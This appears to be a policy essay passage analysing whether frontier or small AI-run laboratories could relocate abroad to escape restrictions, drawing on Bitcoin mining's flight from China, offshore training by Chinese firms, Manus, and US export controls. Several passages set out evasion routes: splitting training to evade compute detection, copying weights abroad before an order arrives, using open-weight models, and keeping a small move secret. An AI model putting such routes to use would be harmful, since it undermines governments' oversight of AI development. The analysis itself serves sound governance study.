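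In ordinary training, each group of chips works on part of a batch of data, and all the groups combine their adjustments to the model's parameters before the next batch begins. For a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, at two bytes per adjustment, each exchange involves 2.1 terabytes and takes 28 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second. Assuming the computation for a batch takes 10 seconds, chips at distant sites would spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

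In another method, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred batches before the sites average their changes. With 500 batches between exchanges, each site computes for 83 minutes and then waits for 28, losing about a quarter of its time. A link ten times as fast cuts the loss to about 3%. These figures are for two sites that exchange everything directly, and compression could reduce the wait further.

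For a few large sites, link speed need not be the main obstacle. Model quality is the harder problem, because the copies diverge between exchanges and their average may be worse than the model a single site would have produced. Each site must also be large enough to train the whole model alone at a reasonable speed, which rules out a frontier run on thousands of scattered machines. How many sites such a run could use is an open question that can't be settled by calculation.

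Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts distributed training among the main threats to attempts to govern AI through its chips. One reason is that programs that detect AI training from power and network use become less accurate when the work is spread across several providers. Splitting a training run could therefore help a laboratory avoid detection as well as find enough chips.

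### Three timetables

A relocation cannot finish until its slowest essential input is in place. Three examples of research operations that might relocate are a stem-cell laboratory with 40 scientists, a frontier AI laboratory that needs a site like Colossus 2, and an AI-run project with five people and 1,000 rented chips.

| Months needed for | Stem-cell laboratory | Frontier AI laboratory | Small AI-run project |
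|---|---|---|---|
| Files | under 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | under 1 |
| People | 24 (assumed) | 24 (assumed) | 0 or 3 (assumed) |
| Building and power | 12 (assumed) | 22 to 60 (partly assumed) | none |
| Equipment or chips | 6 (assumed) | 12 (assumed) | under 1 |
| Company, bank account, contracts | 3 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| The whole move, at least | 24 | 24 to 60 | 1 or 3 |

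The 24 months for people is roughly how long the two agencies in Kansas City took to recover, and assumes that most of the old staff refuse to move. The lower figure for the frontier site is the 16 months that SpaceXAI needed in Memphis plus an assumed six months of planning. The upper figure is the same six months plus Germany's 42, plus a further year to reach full capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that year for a much smaller data centre, so applying it here is another assumption. The same calculation for the Emirates gives 40 months. All the figures assume that work on the different inputs starts on the same day and that no government interferes.

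For the stem-cell laboratory, people are the slowest input. For the frontier laboratory it is usually the site, and this limits how much automation can help. Suppose agents did most of the research and the few people still needed could move within three months. How much sooner the laboratory could leave depends on what compute is waiting for it:

| Compute abroad | Months, human-staffed | Months, AI-run |
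|---|---|---|
| The laboratory has to build a site | 24 to 60 | 22 to 60 |
| A finished building with power, but no chips | 24 | 12 |
| A running site that the laboratory can rent | 24 | 6 |

*Minimum times for the frontier laboratory, on the assumptions above.*

If the laboratory has to build a new site, automation saves two months at most and usually nothing. If a running site is available, it saves a year and a half. The savings shrink if the staff are more willing to move than those in Washington were. If bonuses were enough to bring the necessary people abroad within a year, the human-staffed laboratory would need 12 months in the last two cases. Automation would then save six months in the case with a running site and nothing in the other.

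A laboratory with two years' warning could avoid an interruption by building abroad while it carried on at home, then copying the model on the last day. An immediate ban would stop its work for most of the period in the table.

The small project is the only one of the three that can leave within weeks. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips cost about $26 million a year, just within the spending range where Epoch AI found almost no wait in 2025. Transferring the files takes a day or two. If the law lets the five people supervise from home, the paperwork takes longest. If they have to emigrate, moving them is again the slowest step, and a project that depends on five particular people might never leave.

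The project could do limited but nontrivial work there. Epoch AI calculates that 1,000 H100s can complete a training run of about 10²⁴ operations in two months, the same order of magnitude as the run behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. The agents would need some of the same chips, so the run would take longer. Colossus 2 has about 1,100 times as much compute as those 1,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, so a project that left in a month would still be about three years away from a site of that size.

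## Has machine-run work moved before when it was restricted?

Nobody seems to have moved a frontier AI laboratory abroad to escape a restriction, so these timetables aren't based on a real case. The closest comparisons are businesses in which machines do most of the work. Bitcoin mining is the purest example. The Chinese government banned it in 2021, when China had about half of the world's mining.

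Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners around the world run computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to its public record. The computers guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and the winner gets newly created coins. The hashrate is the total number of guesses all these computers make per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. A miner needs machines, electricity and an internet connection, but very few staff.

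### How much Bitcoin mining left China?

The best figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which estimates each country's share of mining using location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings. The hashrate hit a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, shortly after the ban. By 21 December, just under six months later, it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

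| Hashrate in EH/s | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 71 |
| China | 0 | 40 |
| Kazakhstan | 22 | 25 |
| Russia | 14 | 9 |
| Canada | 12 | 12 |
| All others | 31 | 31 |
| World | 121 | 188 |

*Rounded; partly calculated from the Cambridge centre's national shares.*

Bitcoin mining continued in China after it became illegal. Between August and January the network grew by about 67 EH/s, of which about 40 were in China. The United States added 28, and the gains and losses everywhere else cancelled out. Forkast notes that China's reported hashrate jumped from zero to 30 EH/s in September, right after the government widened its crackdown into a blanket ban.

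China's mining probably rebounded less sharply than the figures suggest. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites within a month. They think many Chinese miners never stopped, but used foreign proxy servers to hide their location until, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, they deemed it safe. If so, some of the mining that the August figures assign to other countries was in China, and mining in other countries grew more after August than the table suggests. Proxy servers probably also explain why Germany and Ireland were credited with 3% and 2% of the world's mining, although the centre knows of no meaningful mining in either country.

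Much of the mining stayed in China. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* puts the country's share of global hashrate before the crackdown at about half, which would be a little under 100 EH/s. China therefore had roughly two-fifths of its former hashrate by January 2022. The covert miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines across many small sites.

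The growth abroad did not all come from Chinese machines either. China's share had already fallen steadily between April 2020 and April 2021, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. American hashrate rose by 66% between January and June 2021, when few Chinese miners could have shipped their machines, then by 63% in just two months, and by another 66% between August and January. At its earlier pace, the United States would have reached about 32 EH/s in August instead of 43. The extra 11 EH/s, about a tenth of China's former hashrate, is a crude estimate of what the ban added at first. It could be too high because some of those machines may have been in China behind American proxies. It could also be too low because miners can take months to ship machines and find somewhere to plug them in, so later growth may include Chinese machines too.

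So the six-month recovery was a mixture of offshoring, growth elsewhere and miners who ignored the ban, and the data do not separate the three well. An unusual feature of Bitcoin helped miners elsewhere grow. The network pays out a fixed number of new coins per batch and adjusts the difficulty of the test to keep batches arriving at the same rate. If half the machines in the world stop, each remaining machine soon earns about twice as many coins, so a ban in one country rewards miners everywhere else. AI companies might gain customers if a rival had to stop, but they have no similar mechanism that guarantees it.

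### What held the miners back

Miners who left China needed cheap power and a government that would tolerate them. Many moved to neighbouring Kazakhstan, where the hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners. Russia had plenty of energy and a long border with China, but its reported hashrate fell by a third. The Cambridge researchers suggest that the Russian central bank deterred miners because it wanted to outlaw mining. More than half of mining in the United States was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, perhaps because of cheap electricity, spare hosting capacity and favourable state laws.

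Power also limits AI, but miners can operate with much less of it at any one site. Suppose each new American machine made 100 trillion guesses a second and drew three kilowatts, as a good one did in 2021. The 28 EH/s that American miners added in five months would be about 280,000 machines drawing 850 megawatts, nearly as much as Colossus 2 could draw after almost 16 months of construction. But the miners could put 300 machines in a shed beside a gas well and 3,000 in an old factory. Each machine guesses on its own, so miners can split them up with almost no loss, which is much harder to do with a large AI training run. A slow connection reduces a miner's income slightly, because a batch that spreads too late may earn no coins.

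The mining machines were also free of export controls, so their owners could ship them to any country that would accept them. The machines were useless for anything but mining, so an owner in Sichuan in July 2021 had to ship, sell, hide or write them off. AI chips have many more uses. If a government banned research on more capable models but let companies keep serving existing ones, an owner could still earn money from the chips at home and would have less reason to send them abroad.

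For these reasons, mining is a better guide to a small AI-run project than to a frontier laboratory. A thousand chips draw a megawatt or so and could fit into somebody else's building, or perhaps be hidden from the authorities as the Chinese miners' machines were. A site like Colossus 2 would be harder to hide because it is visible from space.

### Chinese companies that train models abroad

Companies have also moved large AI training runs abroad, although to get chips rather than looser safety rules. In April 2025 the US government moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest language models in south-east Asia, and that such training had increased steadily since April. TechSpot names Singapore and Malaysia among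 the locations. According to Reuters (2025), the companies leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated.

In a newspaper passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a data-centre operator in Singapore said, "It's an obvious choice to come here." The operator also said that the best models need the best chips and that offshore training was legal, which it was before the US rule of November 2026 on remote access.

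The many outlets that repeated the story all relied on the Financial Times, which cited two people with direct knowledge. Reuters could not immediately verify it. Nobody published how many chips the companies rented or what share of their training went abroad, so the case is better evidence that such an arrangement is practical than that it happened on a large scale.

The coverage doesn't mention any researchers moving, and they had no obvious need to, since they could start a training run in Malaysia from an office in Hangzhou. The work moved offshore while people still did most of the research, which counts against the idea that AI companies have stayed put because their scientists would not emigrate. The move took months at most, because others had already built the data centres and installed the Nvidia chips.

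Alibaba and ByteDance, however, went from a country where the best chips were scarce to countries where they could rent them. An American laboratory avoiding American safety rules would be leaving the country with most of the world's AI computing power. It could use the same kind of lease abroad, but far less computing power would be available, and Chinese tenants would already be competing for it.

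DeepSeek kept its work in China. According to Techzine, it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American restrictions and could keep using them. It has since launched its V4 model on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off*. Three companies under the same restriction therefore found two ways around it, and their choice seems to have depended mostly on what they already had in stock. A laboratory that expected a restriction could prepare in the same way, by stockpiling whatever the new law would make scarce.

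### Manus, which moved its people

The start-up Butterfly Effect took the opposite approach and moved its staff. It began in Beijing in 2022 and launched Manus, an agent that carries out online tasks, in March 2025. Two months later the American investor Benchmark led a funding round of $75 million. The US government then investigated Benchmark under rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Butterfly Effect had planned to send a small team to Singapore to deal with the United States, but it moved all its operations there instead. A source with knowledge of the company told the news agency AFP that the investigation was the main reason for the move, as Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026) reports.

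Fortune (2026) dates the announcement to July 2025, so the move took a few months. Manus laid off dozens of people in Beijing and Wuhan and took its core staff with it. This was much easier than the US Department of Agriculture's relocation, because a company that wants only its best people does not need everyone else to agree to move. Manus was also a product company with no frontier-sized cluster to rebuild, so it had little to wait for besides its staff.

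In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it would buy the start-up Manus for a reported $2 billion. The Chinese authorities objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In January the commerce ministry began examining whether the deal broke China's rules on export control and technology transfer, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026). In March the economic planning commission summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

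Manus had not left China completely, because its people were in Singapore but Butterfly Effect was still registered in China. Tech Brew thought it unclear whether China could block the sale of a company that had left. Meta eventually complied with China's block on the deal. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Meta locked Manus staff out of its data systems at the start of June, and that Manus later told some users that data created since the purchase had to be deleted. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again.

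The government undid the sale but not the relocation. Manus is still in Singapore, and its two founders appeared there at a product launch in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. But the company has built closer ties with China. It considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, as The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June. It is hiring a team to make products for the Chinese market, according to the state-run Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included the Chinese technology company Tencent (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) gives the sum in Singapore dollars).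 The press put its value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, so the founders do not seem to have suffered much financially.

Tom's Hardware points out that Meta's engineers had about six months to learn how Manus worked, and no order can undo what they learned.

Manus could leave quickly because it depended on only a few people, but for the same reason, the government needed to hold only two of them. Alibaba and ByteDance avoided this risk by keeping their staff at home and moving only the computation abroad. However, renting a data centre makes them dependent on its owner and on whichever government controls the chips.

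### Where do American data centres go when a town says no?

In 2026 many American towns, counties and states tried to stop new data centres, mostly because of their water and electricity use. They usually did so with a moratorium, a temporary freeze on new applications. New York became the first state to impose one statewide, and by August more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). In the November elections voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's *數據中心建設受阻 科技巨頭尋求海外布局 甚至探索太空數據中心*.

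These laws restrict the essential input that takes a frontier laboratory longest to obtain, so they are a reasonable test of whether that input moves abroad when restricted. The laws don't restrict research, and existing data centres can keep running.

So far, local bans have given US data centre developers surprisingly little reason to move. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, checked each moratorium against its records of thousands of projects, as Tom's Hardware reports in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. It found that about 21 gigawatts of projects were in areas with a moratorium, but that only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, would probably be late. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online across the US in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2026, and its forecast had barely changed in a year.

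A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site, is in force when the developer needs a permit, and lasts longer than the other causes of delay. Most don't meet all three conditions. Michigan has 45 moratoriums, and they affect practically no planned capacity. In Brownsville, Texas, SpaceX plans to build on land that the city had removed from its limits, so the city's moratorium does not apply. In Pennsylvania, a township's moratorium did apply to a developer, NorthPoint, because the township adopted it before the company filed its application, but NorthPoint is still trying to build there.

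Other estimates are far higher. Goldman Sachs thinks moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres, according to Sunnucks in *Data center diaspora*. Most of the difference is probably because the firms count different projects. SemiAnalysis looked mainly at projects due soon, of which 22 gigawatts already have buildings going up. "Planned" projects include many that exist only on paper. A consultant quoted by Sunnucks cites 633 gigawatts of new American capacity, about 17 times what SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, and not all of it will be built even without public opposition. SemiAnalysis's figure also leaves out Texas, where the governor told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. One law firm expects that pause to last until mid-December.

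When local opposition pushes a project away, the easiest destination is another part of the United States. Nickelsburg's *How the blue wave affects Microsoft and Amazon's data center ambitions* reports that the two companies had already expanded from the Pacific Northwest to Ohio, Georgia and Texas in search of power and fewer obstacles. Two days after the US midterm elections, Google announced a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming, its first there, according to *美期中選舉後的新難題…科技巨擘資料中心可能蓋不下去 考慮海外拓點*, from the Taiwanese news site udn. The Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti told the San Francisco Standard that owners do not much care where a data centre is, so a company that meets a ban in one place can go to another.

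Companies that move to another state instead of abroad resemble the stem-cell researchers who moved to California when they might have gone to Britain. A company that changes states keeps its currency, its suppliers and its access to chips. It can send its chips to Wyoming without federal permission, but would need permission to send them to many foreign sites.

Other states are a good substitute only while enough of them are willing to approve development. Texas has about a quarter of all planned American development, and the researcher Miquel Vila told Nickelsburg that the state "was supposed to be the backup option of everyone". Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants to halt new approvals until the legislature writes rules, and Ohio's governor-elect supports a conditional pause.

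### Announcements and concrete

The evidence that capacity is going abroad consists almost entirely of plans and hints. The most substantial is a $15 billion data-centre programme in Malaysia, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced the day after the election. If that sum includes the chips, it would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts at Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, or roughly 1% of what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027. An investment that large takes more than a day to plan, so the election cannot have caused it, although the growing opposition beforehand might have contributed. The same is true of Google's plans in Wyoming.

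Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the election that building in the United States would get harder and that the company was looking at other countries. But Meta has not named any new foreign project as part of that search, according to Mint's *Meta eyes global expansion for its $145 billion AI push*. Powell McCormick also described a governor-elect who had campaigned against data centres but now wanted to meet, because the state might lose investment and jobs. Talk of going abroad helps a company in such a meeting, which is a reason to discount it. Anthropic's filing for its share offering mentions expansion abroad to "reduce concentration risks", which would make sense for a company of its size even without local opposition to data centres in the United States.

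Barnes (2026) suggests in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* that the companies may turn to Latin America. In IT Brew's *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*, Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller names Canada and Mexico as possibilities, but only after other American states. Sunnucks quotes a Norwegian executive who thinks American AI companies need data centres at home to keep delays short. That may be true for some services, but distance hardly matters for a training run, so training should be among the first kinds of work to move.

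For now the companies mostly seem to be looking for ways to stay. Powell McCormick expects expanding existing sites to be easier, since Meta has had time to win over the neighbours there. OpenAI has promised that its data centres won't strain local resources, and Nvidia is turning to small existing buildings that it can refit, according to Hess (2026), in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies*. Elon Musk responded to the results by saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing".

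It is also too early for relocating companies to have opened many data centres elsewhere. Even in the Emirates, where building one typically takes 22 months, a company that got its permits the day after the election would not open a data centre until autumn 2028.

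## Can a state stop a move when there are few people to hold back?

The Chinese government did not stop Manus from moving its staff to Singapore, but it later gained leverage over the company by barring two of the founders from leaving China. The effect of such a ban depends on whether the rest of the staff can work without the people held back. If a laboratory needs five particular people, holding back any one of them is enough to stop it, but if it needs any five out of twenty, the government has to hold back sixteen.

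Democracies find it hard to stop even one person from leaving. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. It lets governments restrict that right to protect national security, but democracies rarely use the exception to keep skilled workers at home. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled that the State Department could not refuse people passports over their political beliefs, because Congress had not authorised such refusals.

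Contracts are only slightly better at keeping people from leaving. They can forbid a departing researcher to take files or reveal trade secrets, and unvested shares make leaving expensive. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce clauses that forbid staff to join a competitor. The destination country issues the visas, and it may want the researchers.

A government can also let people leave but forbid them to do certain work abroad. Since October 2022, US export rules have required American citizens, wherever they live, to get a licence before they help produce certain advanced chips in China. A similar rule could cover AI research in a foreign haven, though it would be hard to enforce against people who never planned to come back.

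If a laboratory needs only a few people, a government that wants to keep it will probably do better to hold its chips, money and model weights than its staff.

### Could Washington block a frontier company?

In the February 2026 Redwood Research essay, Anders Woodruff argues that the US executive could easily stop a frontier AI company from leaving, and probably would. He is considering a company that wants to escape the US government's power altogether. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, because the government could still reach it if it rented from an American cloud provider.

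The president could block the export of the chips under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. A shipment counts as an export even when a company sends its own chips to its own building abroad and sells nothing.

The president could stop the money with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). If there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, this law lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A relocating company has to buy land, pay builders or open a bank account somewhere, so Woodruff thinks the act would apply even to a company that left its chips behind. Neither step needs the approval of Congress, and people who defy either can go to prison.

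Shortly before Woodruff wrote, the Supreme Court had ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. He answers that tariffs are taxes, while a freeze is an absolute restriction. That seems right, but his case looks weaker on the condition that the threat come from abroad, because an American company would be trying to avoid American law. Woodruff expects the condition to cover frontier AI that leaves American control, and the government has interpreted it broadly before, but a judge might not interpret it that broadly.

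A desperate company could abandon its assets and start again abroad with its people. Woodruff thinks it would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead, and he doubts that what its staff remembered would be enough to compete with the companies that stayed. The US government could threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the company, and any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to turn it away.

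Finally, Woodruff expects the public, Congress and security officials to want to stop a frontier company from leaving, even for an allied country. He compares such a departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The United States has pressured allies before, for instance when it used secondary sanctions to make the EU comply with its sanctions on Iran.

If this argument is right, AI companies cannot credibly threaten to leave when they dislike a proposed law. It depends very little on scientists being unwilling to emigrate. The controls on chips and money would make it at least as hard for an AI-run frontier laboratory to move as for a human-staffed one, since its agents need chips too.

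### What critics of the argument said

One reader of the essay objected that the US government lets Nvidia sell chips to China and lets companies build data centres in the Middle East. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence that the administration is more permissive than he had thought. But he thinks the cases differ because the profits and jobs from Nvidia's chip sales stay in America. The government can also stop chip sales later if AI becomes more strategically important, but it can hardly force a company to come back.

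Another reader said that a frontier company need not run its own data centres, so it could move to Europe and keep using American ones. Woodruff's scenario excludes this, because the company would still depend on the United States. Moving its legal seat can free a company from a state's corporate law, but it would help little against a ban on large training runs, since the training would still take place in Texas or Indiana.

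A third objection was that firms in friendly countries already hire researchers from American laboratories and buy American chips, and Washington doesn't mind. Mistral's founders and many of its staff, for example, came from Meta and Google DeepMind. Woodruff agrees that staff can leave, but says they can't take the intellectual property, the money or enough chips. He also thinks a clear mass exodus would provoke politicians more than the trickle of people to Mistral does.

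This reply works well for human-staffed laboratories, which need many people, but much less well for AI-run research, which may need only a trickle of them. If five people can direct the agents, they can resign in different months and fly out separately, and no politician will notice the move.

They would still need a model for the agents to run on.

### Does any law stop the weights from leaving?

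Woodruff wrote that moving a company's intellectual property out of the country would be illegal. A reader doubted that export restrictions applied to model weights. The law on this has changed since the essay appeared, and each of them is now partly right.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). According to The National Law Review, the control covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. At a rate of 10²⁴ operations in two months, a project with 1,000 H100 chips would need almost 17 years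 to train such a model, so the control could only have applied to the large companies.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says that a new rule published on 19 November 2026 formalises the repeal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal includes the control on weights. The US control list therefore no longer has its one entry written for model weights, and no published rule now requires a licence for exporting the weights of advanced models in general.

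The government can still impose such a requirement on a single company, as it did on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Anthropic said it could not shut out only foreigners at such short notice, and it switched both models off for everybody that evening.

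The law firm Mayer Brown analyses the letter in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software over a network is not an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

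A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with added safeguards, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government never published any of this in the Federal Register, its official journal, so outsiders cannot easily tell which conditions still apply.

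The episode supports Woodruff's claim that the executive can act quickly and without Congress, but it is weaker evidence that the executive could stop a company determined to leave. Anthropic had strong reasons to obey, because its staff, customers and chips were in the United States and it was preparing to sell shares there. A letter also has to arrive before the company sends the weights abroad, and copying a large model to another country can take a quarter of an hour. After that, the government can prosecute whoever sent the file but can't recover it.

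Woodruff thinks people would notice an illegal copy, because a highly capable model that appeared without any large training run would look suspicious. That is plausible if the laboratory sells access to the model, but a laboratory that used it only to run its own research agents would not need to show it to anyone.

Emigrants may not have to take a model with them. The best Chinese models have open weights, which anybody can download and run. The National Law Review reports that the US government's evaluators put one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. In July they judged another, GLM-5.2, to be about as good as an American model from six months earlier. Five researchers could leave the United States, download one of these models and rent chips, all without exporting any weights or hardware. IEEPA would help only if the government was willing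 to treat such a small move as a national emergency.

### The rule of November 2026

American controls on chips are much better developed than those on weights, and the November rule extended them to chips that customers rent. BIS released it on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from training models in foreign data centres with American chips, as Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly done. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

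TPP stands for total processing performance. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips.

This fits TechCrunch's estimate of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats.

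BIS anticipated some obvious ways round the rule. A customer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its work among data centres networked into a single pool, because their capacity is counted together, according to Holland & Knight. The owner of a foreign data centre also needs permission if it starts to supply a restricted customer on that scale, even though the chips are already abroad and have not moved, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

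None of this would stop an American laboratory from moving to Norway, because Norway is not under embargo. But BIS could fairly easily adapt the rule to cover such a move, for instance by adding companies that had left the United States to avoid its laws. The threshold is low enough that a rule of this kind would cover even a small project with 1,000 H100s, which come to 15.8 million TPP, though not one with 700.

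The rule already makes it less attractive for an American company to move its headquarters abroad. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report every month. A company that moved would lose that exemption. In the United Arab Emirates, where data centres are built faster than in most countries, only transactions among preapproved entities are exempt.

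The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the agency now appears to claim more authority than it used to, although it had earlier asked Congress to grant it that authority by law. The bill that would do so, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January but had not become law by 22 November. If a court decides that BIS needed the act, the US government will still control the sale of chips but will have less power over who rents them.

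### Leaving one data centre at a time

The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed an obstacle to gradual departures. The rule let companies build data centres around the world under a single authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Woodruff adds that American companies had to keep at least half their compute in the United States. BIS never enforced these limits.

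Woodruff expects a political backlash even against a company that moved its staff and data centres abroad gradually. This seems one of the weaker steps in his argument. A backlash needs a triggering event, and opening a fifth foreign data centre to serve foreign customers isn't much of one. After several years, the company might have enough compute abroad to continue its research without any American sites.

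Even after moving, the company would still be exposed to US government control, because American chips remain subject to export rules wherever they are and it would have to replace them every three to six years. A gradual move therefore protects the company against a sudden order to stop work at home, but not against a government willing to cut off its chip supply for years.

On 20 November President Trump threatened to close this route as well. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he told reporters, then added that they could do so but would pay "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. Trump mentioned a planned data centre in Finland but didn't name a company. Google had announced in September that it would invest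 €13 billion in the country. The White House repeated the pledge in its summary of the briefing but didn't explain how it would work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

The threat has no legal force by itself. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that only Congress can create a tax, though it can delegate some powers to the president, and that Trump named no law that would let him impose this one. A tariff would not work either, because a data centre in Finland is not an import. As of 22 November the proposal was still not settled policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026), and Trump had given no rate or timetable. If he wants legislation, he will probably have to get it through a Congress in which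 Democrats control both chambers from January.

Even as a threat, the tax is some evidence for Woodruff's view of political will. Trump was objecting to ordinary foreign construction by American companies, so he would presumably object more to a company that left altogether. But a tax that fell only on American companies could backfire, because it would give those with the most foreign data centres a reason to become foreign companies.

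The strategy still assumes that whoever is in office wants to use it. The president decides how to use the export powers, and a president who disliked a research restriction that Congress had passed could grant companies licences to leave. The federal government would also have little reason to act if the restriction came from California and the company moved to Texas. Most other governments could not copy the strategy. Britain, for example, could not cut off a departing laboratory's chips, because it does not control the companies that design them or the tools used to make them.

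### Could a laboratory leave in secret?

Woodruff thinks a frontier company could not leave in secret. It would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff and move large amounts of equipment and money, so journalists would hear of it, and then the government would too. Automation weakens the part of this argument about staff. If *n* people know about a planned move, and each independently has the same small chance *p* of revealing it, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

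| People who know | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

*Illustrative figures.*

A laboratory with ten people might well keep its secret, but one with a thousand would need extraordinary loyalty. Outsiders who understand what is happening count too, so if ten staff need forty such bankers, lawyers and landlords, the row for fifty people applies. A small laboratory also has fewer people who might think the move is dangerous or illegal and go to the press, and its founders can choose colleagues who agree with them.

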